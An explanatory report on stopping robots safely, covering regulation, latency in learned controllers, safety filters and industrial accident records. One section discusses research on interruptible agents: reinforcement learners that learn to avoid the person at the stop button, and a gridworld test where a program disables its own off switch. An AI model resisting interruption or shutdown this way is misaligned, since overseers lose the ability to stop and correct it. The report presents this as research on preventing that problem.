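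The amendment also postpones the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028, so the move did not cause the delay. The content of the new requirements is less certain because the Commission still has to write them. Ståhl and Romani's concern about records also has some basis in the existing text. The Machinery Regulation requires certain machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on safety decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance to the authorities. This clause does not give the forklift driver a right to see the data.

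### Planning for withdrawn permission

Most stops happen because of a fault or a person in the way. A robot can also lose permission to act while it is working correctly, for example when a manager cancels the job. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that plants approve in advance how the robot should end its action in such cases, because stopping midway can create new risks.

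For an arm that moves crates onto a pallet, a plan might look like this:

| Situation when permission ends | Planned response |
|---|---|
| The arm has not yet gripped a crate | Stop where it is |
| It is carrying a crate | Lower it onto a marked spot, then stop |
| The crate is halfway onto the pallet | Finish placing it, then stop |
| A person enters the area during any of these | Make a protective stop immediately |

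Some plants may already have suitable plans if they use PackML or ISA-88. PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, distinguishes between holding, stopping and aborting. ISA-88 is a standard for controlling batch processes, such as mixing chemicals. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check how much of the task these already cover.

One objection is that such a plan lets a robot keep moving after somebody has told it not to work. If the arm takes two seconds to lower a crate at 0.5 m/s, it moves another metre. The plan therefore needs a time limit, and a stop command has to override the plan. Under the Machinery Regulation, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once somebody has given a stop command.

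Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing the plan by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's response with the approved one. If the true failure rate were 1%, about 300 tests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But random tests mostly fall in the easy parts of a task, as work on the humanoid stoppability monitor showed. It therefore makes sense to add tests at moments when the robot is gripping or placing something.

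### Who may restart the robot?

The European Union generally requires a deliberate action on a control to restart a stopped machine. Resetting an emergency stop button must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. In automatic mode, however, a machine may restart by itself if this creates no danger. That exception suits a robot that has paused for someone to walk past. It is less suitable when a person has withdrawn the robot's permission to move, because the reason may be something no sensor can detect, such as a technician's plan to enter the cell.

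The regulation does not specify who must approve a restart. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording who approved the planned response and what authority existed throughout the action, which would at least show who had the right to let the robot continue. Two people may need to agree to a restart: the person who withdrew permission, who knows whether the reason still applies, and someone with a clear view of the area, who can check that it is empty.

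Maintenance workers follow a similar practice called lockout. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the machine's power switch, and nobody can turn the machine on until every worker has removed their own. A robot that a supervisor can restart from another building needs a similar safeguard, because a technician crouching behind it may not appear on any camera.

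## What changes when a learned model chooses the robot's movements?

When a supervisor tells a robot to clear a table, a program determines the individual movements. On older robots, somebody wrote or taught that program step by step. On many newer ones, it is a learned controller, which engineers train on data. One widely used design, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the angles of the robot's joints. It outputs small movements, such as shifting the hand a few millimetres or closing the gripper.

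People usually supply the training data by driving a robot through the task remotely, and the model learns to imitate them. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that imitation only reproduces behaviour from these demonstrations, so even a well-trained model cannot guarantee safe movement. If nobody reached across the table during the demonstrations, the model has no example of how to respond when somebody does.

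### Why models plan movements in blocks

A robot may need a new command every 20 milliseconds, and large models take longer than that to produce one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of π0, a model with 3 billion parameters that spends 46 ms processing its inputs on a fast graphics card before it starts generating movements.

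The model produces movements in blocks, which researchers call action chunks. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes a setup in which the robot sends its latest observation to the model, which may run on a remote server, and queues the movements the model returns.

Blocks also keep the robot's behaviour consistent. Many models build a block by starting from random numbers and refining them in five or ten steps, so two blocks based on nearly the same image can differ. One may take the robot to the left of a cup and the other to the right. A robot that kept switching between them would jerk back and forth, or hit the cup.

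### How far a robot travels on an old image

Black and colleagues used π0.5, a later model whose blocks contain 50 movements of 20 ms each, or one second of motion. A robot moving at 1 m/s that carries out a whole block travels a metre based on one image. If a person steps into its path just after the camera takes that image, the movements in the block don't account for them.

Robots usually carry out only part of each block before starting a new one. In the standard method that Black and colleagues tested, the robot makes 25 movements and then pauses while the model calculates the next block. At 1 m/s, the robot would still travel half a metre during those 25 movements.

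The reaction time depends on when the person appears. If c is the time the model needs to calculate a block and m is the time the robot spends moving before the next image, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, give these ranges:

- A robot that pauses to calculate reacts after between c and 2c + m.
- A robot that keeps moving while the model calculates reacts after between c and c + m.

They measured c for π0.5 on two graphics cards and used the shortest workable m. The last two columns are calculated from their formulas and do not include braking.

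| Graphics card | While the model calculates | Average reaction | Longest reaction | Furthest travel at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (RTX 4090) | Robot pauses | 170 ms | 260 ms | 0.10 m |
| Fast (RTX 4090) | Robot keeps moving | 130 ms | 180 ms | 0.18 m |
| Cheaper (RTX 4060) | Robot pauses | 622 ms | 940 ms | 0.33 m |
| Cheaper (RTX 4060) | Robot keeps moving | 470 ms | 637 ms | 0.64 m |

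The robot that keeps moving while it calculates reacts sooner than the one that stands still to calculate, but it can travel almost twice as far before it reacts. For somebody in the way, that distance matters more than the reaction time. Most researchers who study delay still try to remove the pauses, because they slow the work down.

### Revising a block while it runs

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, starts calculating the next block of movements while the robot is still carrying out the current one. The robot will make several more of the old movements before the new block is ready, so the method treats those as fixed and calculates the rest to match. Movements soon after the fixed ones stay close to the old plan, and later ones can change more.

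The calculation took 97 ms with the method and 76 ms without it, and network communication added 10 to 20 ms. This delay committed the robot to about six movements before a new image could change what it did. Adding another 200 ms of delay raised this to about 16 movements, or roughly a third of a second.

The team tested the method on six tasks for a robot with two arms, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. The added delay did not reduce the amount of work the robot completed. This is good evidence that the movements stay smooth, but it is little help in judging how soon the robot would respond to a person, because the tasks did not require it to. With the added delay, two rival methods that averaged overlapping blocks shook the robot so violently that they triggered its protective stop.

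Lu and colleagues shortened the reaction time. They found that the next few movements are easier to predict than later ones, so their model finishes the first movement in one refinement step instead of ten and sends it immediately. This cut the average reaction time from 130 to 112 ms on the fast card and from 470 to 372 ms on the cheaper one. The gain is modest because the model still has to process the image first.

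*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared four ways of coping with delay in simulation. Without any of them, the success rate for handling objects fell from about 61% with no delay to 10–12% with a delay of 20 control steps. The best method still reached about 58%. It leaves the large model unchanged and adds a small network that corrects every movement using the latest image.

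Delay also depends on where the model runs. Agouzoul's estimates for π0 range from 3 ms on a datacentre chip beside the robot to 273 ms on a slow cloud server reached over 4G. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts that delays will increase as models grow and move to remote computers. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026), the time for one complete calculation rose from 103 to 243 ms as the model grew. This model has a large part that interprets the scene and a smaller part that plans movements, and only the large part became slower. The system therefore makes movements wait only for the smaller part, so they may be based on an older interpretation of the scene.

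Some developers also want to run the movements faster, since demonstrations are often slow because people drive robots cautiously. In *Same Path, Less Time*, Chen (2026) has the robot follow a model's planned path more quickly, except while the gripper opens or closes. In simulation with delays of about 150 ms or more, this raised the number of tasks completed in a given time by 33% for one model and 104% for another. In a separate test with moving objects, the faster robot did about as well as one that moved continuously at the original speed. Speeding up therefore seems to help mainly when nothing else moves, which no one can guarantee in a shared workspace.

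### Telling the model to stop and stopping the motors

If a worker says "stop" to such a robot, the word is another instruction to the model and has no effect until the model's next decision. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the part that interprets the scene and instruction updates three to five times a second, while the part that plans movements runs at every control step. An instruction that just misses one update waits 0.4 to 0.7 seconds for the next one to finish. The model may also misunderstand the instruction, or may have learned from demonstrations in which nobody said "stop".

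A separate safety controller doesn't have to wait for the model.

| Way to intervene | When it can change the movement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction to the model | At the next decision, up to 0.4–0.7 s later in the example above | The model misinterprets it |
| Safety filter between model and motors | At the next command, typically within 0.05 s | The sensors put the person in the wrong place |
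| Independent safety controller | After 0.07–0.12 s of electronics in the Siemens cell | The robot still has to brake, or keep its balance |

The safety controller needs to be independent so that one fault cannot both cause a dangerous movement and block the stop. Suppose a model makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and the stop fails once in 1,000 times somebody needs it. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide about once in a million hours. If one in ten of the faults that cause dangerous movements also disables the stop, they coincide about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

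A shared computer, power supply, camera or network can make the two failures happen together. A safety program that runs on the model's computer may freeze when the computer does, and one that runs separately but uses the model's camera gets no usable image when something covers the lens. The humanoid in the Siemens cell, for example, received its stop command on the same computer that ran its balancing program.

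### How a safety filter changes a movement

A safety filter checks each movement that the model proposes and alters it only as far as needed to keep the robot within a safe set. Huang and colleagues define this set with a function h(x), where x is the robot's state. The state is safe as long as:

h(x) ≥ 0

In the simplest case, h is the distance between robot and person minus a margin. Checking only that h is still positive would be too late, since the robot needs room to slow down. The filter therefore limits how fast h may shrink:

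rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. Among all the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the model's. Parma and colleagues' control barrier function, described earlier, works on the same principle.

If the person stands still, the condition limits the robot's approach speed to α × h. With α = 10 per second and 5 cm left before the margin, the limit is 0.5 m/s. If the model proposes moving at 0.7 m/s toward the person and 0.7 m/s to the side, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

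The constant α also has to be low enough for the robot's brakes. Following this limit means slowing down at a rate of α × v, which at 1 m/s and α = 10 is 10 m/s², three times what the arm in the earlier worked example could manage. For that arm, α could be at most 3.33 at 1 m/s, so it would have to begin slowing 30 cm before the margin. At 2 m/s, it would have to begin slowing 1.2 m before the margin.

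### What happens when the filter's information is wrong

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, added a safety filter to the learned model π0.5 without retraining the model. The filter encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five virtual ellipsoids and keeps these away from a sixth, which encloses an object the robot should not touch. The filter took at most 2.2 ms in 99% of control steps, while π0.5 took about 177 ms to produce each block of actions on the same laptop processor.

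In simulation, the filter cut the share of runs in which the robot disturbed the object from 65.6% to 27.3%. A small real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed its task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. The reductions in disturbance and contact are useful, but a protective stop that missed a person in 3 of 16 cases would be unacceptable.

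The mathematical guarantee assumes that the filter has the exact position of everything and that the object stays still. Agarwal tested how much this matters by moving the object after the filter had located it. A shift of 2.5 cm left 82% of the filter's benefit, and a shift of 5 cm left 28%. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, the program that identifies the dangerous object chose the wrong one, so the filter protected that object instead.

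Moving objects are harder still for the filter, which updated the object's position every quarter of a second and ignored its speed between updates. The simulated objects moved at 5 cm/s, so they covered just over a centimetre between updates, while a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 40 cm. To allow for the person's speed, the condition has to limit the closing speed to α × h. A robot close to somebody walking toward it may then be unable to meet the condition even by standing still, and would have to back away.

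Sometimes no command meets the condition. Agarwal's program then carries out the model's original movement and records the event, which suits an experiment but not a robot beside people. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists requirements for a safety filter, including a fallback for such cases, up-to-date information about the robot's state and corrections that the robot can carry out. In the real-arm test, the model and the filter also used the same laptop processor and camera, so neither device could provide an independent check.

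The filter's corrections can also push the arm off its usual path and into a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, where the model chooses poor movements. Huang and colleagues addressed this by collecting demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, such as curving to the left or right, without changing the total number of demonstrations. In the best case, 90% of runs on a real arm were both safe and successful, compared with 0% for models with standard training.

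### Learning from human corrections

Human corrections can fill the same gap in the training data. In a common approach, a person watches the robot and takes over by remote control when it is about to make a mistake. The system records the camera images and the person's movements, and engineers add these recordings to the demonstrations and retrain the model. The new examples come from situations that the model's errors lead to and that a skilled demonstrator would rarely get into.

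A model that only imitates the person's corrections is not penalized for being interrupted. In reinforcement learning, however, a program tries actions and learns which earn the most reward. An interruption usually means less reward, so the program may learn to avoid whatever leads to one. This is useful if it learns to avoid the mistake, but dangerous if it learns to avoid the person who can press the stop button.

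### Which methods learn to avoid interruption?

Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for working outside is therefore only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which its owner never wanted.

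Deleting the interrupted attempts from the training data may not solve this, because the remaining data would probably be biased too. Orseau and Armstrong instead have the interruption take control of the robot's own actions, for example by switching to a program that drives it indoors. The robot then needs to learn as if this would never happen again. Whether it does so depends on how it estimates the value of an action:

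- **Q-learning** adds the reward to the value of the *best* action available next, whatever the robot actually does. Being forced to drive indoors doesn't change what carrying the box would have been worth, so working outside keeps its value of 1.
- **Sarsa** adds the reward to the value of the action that *actually* comes next, including a forced one. The value of working outside falls to 0.5.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls a learning program safely interruptible if human interruptions don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not, though Sarsa gains it if, after an interruption, it learns from the action it would have chosen itself. The paper also proves a weaker version of the result for an idealised program that can learn any predictable environment, and presents this as a counterexample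 to the view that a superintelligent machine would necessarily resist being shut down.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a limited number of situations, each of which the robot can always reach again. A robot that can break something or injure someone doesn't meet that assumption. The robot must also keep trying every action, so the method sometimes has to ignore the stop button during training. In one schedule Orseau and Armstrong suggest, the chance of ignoring it after t steps can be 1 ÷ log(t). That is still 7% after a million steps, or about five and a half hours at 50 steps per second. The result concerns what a program learns from interruptions. It cannot replace a real robot's emergency stop, which has to work every time.

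Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a robot's behaviour directly, without estimating the value of each action, could easily be made safe to interrupt. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says that policy-gradient methods, a large family of these, are like Sarsa in that they are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. It also provides a small simulated test in which a program can disable its own off switch. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the question to several programs that learn together. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes that the original method works only if the limit on interruptions relaxes slowly enough.

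A model that only imitates demonstrations is unlikely to learn to avoid interruptions, because it isn't trained to maximize a reward that an interruption could reduce. The problem can arise when developers improve such a model with reinforcement learning, as some already do to make it safer. They would then need to check how their training method handles interruptions.

### What safety computers for robots provide

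Chip makers now sell computers that run a learned model and safety functions side by side. NVIDIA describes its IGX Thor as having a "safety island", a part of the chip with its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs, physically isolated from the part that runs the AI. This separation addresses several of the links between failures described above. A program on the island can send stop signals or change the robot's speed even if the part that runs the AI has crashed.

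The island can also switch protection off. In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift loads a trailer, where its own sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles. AI software detects people in images of the loading area from the building's cameras. While the area is empty and the forklift is inside the trailer, the island mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. It turns the system back on when a worker enters the area or when another program detects a blocked camera or too great a change in lighting.

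Muting a forklift's own sensors when cameras detect no one nearby could prevent many needless stops, but it makes the onboard protection depend on a learned model. If the cameras miss a worker crouching behind a pallet, the forklift's sensors are muted when they are needed. Isolated hardware doesn't help with this error, because the hardware would be acting correctly on wrong information.

NVIDIA and QNX describe certification differently. NVIDIA calls the island "SIL 3 capable", meaning it could support that level in a suitable system, but elsewhere says the platform is "targeting" SIL 2. QNX says in *Simplifying Safety in Robotics* that its safety operating system, "along with NVIDIA IGX Thor", is pre-certified up to SIL 3.

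An announcement by NVIDIA (2026) on 22 June set out what outside bodies had done by then:

| Body | What it had done |
|---|---|
| TÜV Rheinland | Was inspecting IGX Thor, its software and its sensor link for readiness for certification |
| TÜV SÜD | Had inspected the Thor chip and the core software against ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars |
| ANAB, a US accreditation board | Had accredited NVIDIA's own inspection laboratory |

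TÜV Rheinland has also inspected the forklift's safety concept, according to NVIDIA. None of these steps certifies a complete robot. NVIDIA's laboratory checks whether customers have built the company's safety products into their robots correctly, and NVIDIA leaves final certification to outside agencies. The accreditation is meant to show that the laboratory is competent and impartial, but NVIDIA still has a commercial interest in the products the laboratory inspects.

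Agility, the first company to adopt the system, is using it to detect people around its Digit humanoid. A certificate for the computer would cover how rarely the hardware and basic software fail dangerously. Agility would still have to show how reliably the detection program recognises a person, and how far Digit travels before it stops.

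## What do accidents show about stopping robots in time?

Most accident records involve older robots without the learned controllers described above, typically a fixed arm repeating one program behind a fence. The records still show how people came to be in a robot's way and whether anyone was in a position to stop it.

### The first deaths

Robert Williams, aged 25, died at a Ford plant in Michigan on 25 January 1979. He had to fetch parts by hand because the automated storage system had a fault, according to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026). He climbed to the third level of the racks, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. The robot kept working, and about half an hour passed before anyone found him, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Switching off the vehicles before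 he climbed up would have helped Williams. A stop button could not have, because he was facing away and his colleagues didn't know he was in danger.

Posch writes that in 1981 Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, climbed over a safety fence and accidentally activated a robot, which crushed him. His colleagues saw the danger and wanted to act, but didn't know how because they were unaware that opening the fence would have cut the power.

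The best-documented early case is the death of a 34-year-old die-casting operator in Michigan in 1984. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the NIOSH investigation. The operator entered the robot's area with an air hose, perhaps to clear scrap metal off the floor. The robot went through 27 programmed steps in about a minute. Its rear end pinned him against a steel pole meant to restrain the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest.

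The worker at the next machine couldn't see the trapped man, and went to look only after hearing the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Co-workers tried several times to move the robot away with a teach pendant, but failed. The director of manufacturing freed him with a pendant from another robot, but he died five days later.

The coroner found no visible crushing injuries. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a report from the CDC, the US public health agency, gives the cause of death as brain damage after the worker's heart and breathing stopped. The delay in freeing him may therefore have mattered more than the force of the blow. The robot had already stalled, so a stop command alone would not have released him. It had to back away. Sanderson and colleagues suggest programming robots to reverse when they meet an unexpected obstruction.

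They also write that the main cause may have been the operator's own behaviour, since his training had warned him not to enter. But the layout seems at least as much to blame, because the safety rail left gaps of 81 and 48 cm and the robot trapped him against the pole.

Sanderson and colleagues found similarities with four earlier deaths in Japan. In all five cases, they write, an experienced worker went in to fix a problem, and the robot struck from behind and pushed the worker against other equipment. Someone who doesn't see a robot coming has no chance to react, however fast they react in a laboratory.

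### One accident per 45 robot-years

Helander and colleagues report that an early Swedish study of how often robots hurt people found 15 accidents among 270 robots over 2.5 years. That is one accident per 45 robot-years. Industrial presses, previously the most hazardous industrial machines, had one per 50 machine-years.

This difference means little because it is based on only 15 accidents. If accidents happen at random, the true rate for robots could plausibly be anywhere from one per 27 to one per 80 robot-years. The rate also doesn't account for how many hours people spent near the robots. Pushing the wrong controls was a common cause, so in some cases the person who might have stopped the robot may have set it moving.

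In a later Swedish series of 36 injuries, which Sanderson and colleagues cite, 14 occurred during normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setting up. CDC reports that unauthorised entry accounted for 5.1% of robot injuries in a Swedish survey and 11.2% in a Japanese one, so most injured workers were probably allowed to be where they were. Keeping people out would not have protected a programmer or repairer whose job required them to be there.

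### Six accidents at close quarters

Later US records describe several cases in which a robot struck someone who was adjusting equipment or clearing a fault. *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, gives OSHA's summary of a death on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old worker had adjusted a sensor and asked the operator to restart the equipment as a test. The worker watched three robots complete two cycles without incident, then entered one robot's area during the third. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a device that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull.

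As far as the summary shows, the robot was following its normal program when a person stepped into its path, so the operator had no wrong movement to recognise. The two uneventful cycles may also have made the third look safe.

Two other summaries describe injuries that the workers apparently survived:

- In 2017, a worker entered a cell to adjust guide rails. The robot started a cycle and pinned the worker against a conveyor, puncturing their chest, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*.
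- In 2019, a worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door. The robot arm ruptured the worker's intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

An interlock normally keeps a machine from running while the door to its cell is open. If someone closes the door from inside, the interlock no longer protects them, because a closed door doesn't show that the cell is empty.

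A stationary robot can mislead people into thinking it is safe to approach. In June 2016, the assembly line at the Ajin USA car parts plant in Alabama had stopped, and 20-year-old Regina Allen Elsea entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. OSHA said the robot "restarted abruptly" and crushed her (Claims Journal, 2016). Clearing the fault may have given the robot the signal it needed to restart, although OSHA did not identify the cause in its statement.

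OSHA cited Ajin for failing to prevent machinery from starting during maintenance and for letting workers enter without shutting down and securing the energy supply. ISHN's *Temp worker crushed to death by robot* also quotes David Michaels, then head of OSHA, who blamed the carmakers' high production targets and said the supplier appeared to have cut corners on safety to meet them. His statement is more direct evidence than the experiments provide that production pressure can weaken safety protections, though it is still a regulator's accusation.

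In two older cases, the worker's own action started the movement. OSHA's 1994 record *Employee crushed to death by activated robot* describes a worker who was holding the robot's controls while bending over a wheel to check settings. The worker apparently activated the robot, which came in to collect the wheel and crushed them against it. NIOSH reports that in Nebraska in 1999, a 23-year-old operator's foot tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform came down on the operator's head. Tripping this sensor started the machine, whereas tripping a light curtain would stop it.

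The table considers who could have intervened and what might have worked better. These are inferences from brief accounts, not findings by the investigators.

| Accident | Who might have stopped the robot? | What might have prevented the injury? |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, wheel changeover | The worker, but only after noticing the mistake | Removing power before leaning in |
| 1999, falling platform | Probably nobody | A start signal that a stray foot cannot trigger |
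| 2016, sensor fault | Probably nobody, since the line had stopped | Locking out the power before entry |
| 2017, guide rails | Unknown | Locking out the power before entry |
| 2018, third cycle | The operator, if watching the worker | Watching from outside, or a sensor inside the robot's area |
| 2019, closed door | Unknown | A restart that requires checking the cell first |

None of the six accounts gives the robot's speed, its distance from the worker or the time anyone took to react. Slower movement might have helped some of these workers, but ensuring that the robot could not move would probably have helped more. A robot that starts 30 cm from a person reaches them in 1.2 seconds at 0.25 m/s and in 0.3 seconds at 1 m/s. Even 1.2 seconds is shorter than the slow reaction that the Japanese guidance allowed for.

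Freedom of movement also contributed. In the 1999 and 2018 accidents, the robots came from above, and in 1984 the robot struck with its rear end. CDC notes that workers readily recognise the danger from a robot's arm but may overlook its other moving parts.

### Deaths and severe injuries across the United States

Layne searched the US census of fatal work injuries for robot-related deaths and found 41 from 1992 to 2017. In 32 of them, a robot struck the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance, including 12 while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Stationary robots accounted for 34 deaths and mobile robots for seven.

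The number of deaths barely changed, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but Layne had no figures for how many US workers were near robots or for how long.

Maintenance appears in the records of 42% of the deaths in the earlier period and 73% in the later one. Maintenance may have come to account for a larger share of deaths, but Layne points out that the descriptions also became more detailed.

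Nonfatal robot injuries differ somewhat from fatal ones. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders, Şener and Chen analysed 77 robot accidents from OSHA's reports of severe injuries between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet. The researchers recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. A sensor that tracks only a person's torso could keep the robot's body away from the person but fail to detect a finger in the robot's gripper.

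### Two decades of injury claims in Ohio

The most detailed recent study also covers less serious injuries. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched insurance claims for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "AGV" (a driverless vehicle). Three reviewers independently read each of the 2,399 matches and kept 1,076. The team then classified the robots using the claim descriptions, which were only one to three sentences long.

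| Question about the robot | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it have power? | 48.5% | 18.8% | 32.7% |
| Was it in a cage? | 13.9% | 31.2% | 54.8% |
| Was it mobile? | 5.9% | 87.1% | 7.0% |

About 85% of the claims involved at most seven days off work, and one involved a death. A faster stop could have prevented only some of these injuries. Contact with objects or equipment caused 57.9% of all the injuries, but that figure includes people who bumped into something themselves. Another 20.6% came from overexertion, such as lifting parts, and 10.6% from falls, slips and trips. In at least 18.8% of cases, the robot had no power, so there was no powered movement to stop.

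Reaching for a safety device can itself be dangerous. In one claim, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel moved and ran over his hand.

Suresh and colleagues report that 75.7% of the claims involved "robotic arms for collaborative applications". They used this category for applications such as welding, assembly and material handling, and many of the claims date from before the standards for collaborative arms appeared in 2012 and 2016. The figure therefore does not mean that three quarters of the injuries involved the slow, force-limited arms that people usually call collaborative robots.

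The yearly number of claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues think better standards and technology may have contributed. This is plausible, but they lacked the reliable employee counts needed to calculate injury rates. The period also ended in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories for weeks. The insurance data cover about two thirds of Ohio's workers and exclude most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves.

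Temporary employment agencies accounted for 114 of the claims, 98 of them from people working in manufacturing. Elsea was also a temporary worker. Somebody new to a plant is less likely to know that a stationary robot may be waiting for a signal, and may be less willing to stop the line.

### What accident records leave out

Accident records contain almost no successful interventions. If workers stopped a robot in time in 99 out of 100 dangerous situations, the records would include only the one in which they didn't. The records therefore can't show how often a stop button prevents an injury. They do show situations in which a button offers little protection, such as when the victim is facing away or has entered a cell that appears to be idle.

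Comparing risks also requires knowing how long people spend near robots. Suppose one plant has 100 fenced robots, and technicians spend 10 hours a year inside each cell. Another has 10 robots that each share space with a worker for 2,000 hours a year. If each plant has one accident a year, the second has ten times as many accidents per robot, but the first has 20 times as many per hour spent near a robot. Most accident statistics include neither the number of robots nor the hours people spend near them.

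Robot accidents are hard to count because investigators often have to search for them by keyword. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list 20 events from January 2019 to February 2024, nine of them fatal. One of the nine deaths was from natural causes, and another of the 20 entries is about someone who lost a finger while removing a tyre. Searches can also miss accidents described with a different word, such as "manipulator". CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* says a standard classification for robot injuries would help.

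To find out how much speed matters, investigators would also need to know the robot's speed and position, when the person entered its path and when anyone pressed stop. Records of near misses would be especially useful because they include cases where a stop worked.

### A humanoid near miss and a lawsuit

The injury studies end between 2017 and 2022, too early to show much about walking robots. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes a 2025 incident in which a Unitree H1 hanging from a crane in a laboratory thrashed about, brought the crane down and narrowly missed nearby technicians. The account is an AI-generated summary that does not represent the OECD's official views, so it is weak evidence for the details.

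The summary gives no cause. A balancing program may have been adjusting the robot's posture while its feet had no floor to push against. Cutting the power is not safe when a humanoid is standing, but it probably would have been while the crane still held this robot up. A person would have needed a stop control out of reach of the robot's limbs.

A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, raises the question of whether companies record such near misses. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he told executives about safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

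The complaint alleges that tests of the Figure 02 robot produced far more force than it takes to fracture an adult's skull, according to a legal summary by DDG. It also alleges that a robot struck and deeply dented a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee, and that Figure had no formal system for tracking incidents and near misses. Gruendel says he recommended maintaining a certified emergency stop. He also says the company removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons without approval from its safety staff.

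Futurism reports an allegation that the impacts were "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". In the spring model behind the contact limits, force is proportional to speed, so if the allegation is right, the same part of the robot would have to move at about a twentieth of its test speed to reduce the force to that threshold. A certified emergency stop would not solve this problem at close range.

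Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods" that the company would discredit. Figure had not filed a response in court when the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* was published. The lawsuit's current status is unconfirmed, and no ruling or settlement has been found.
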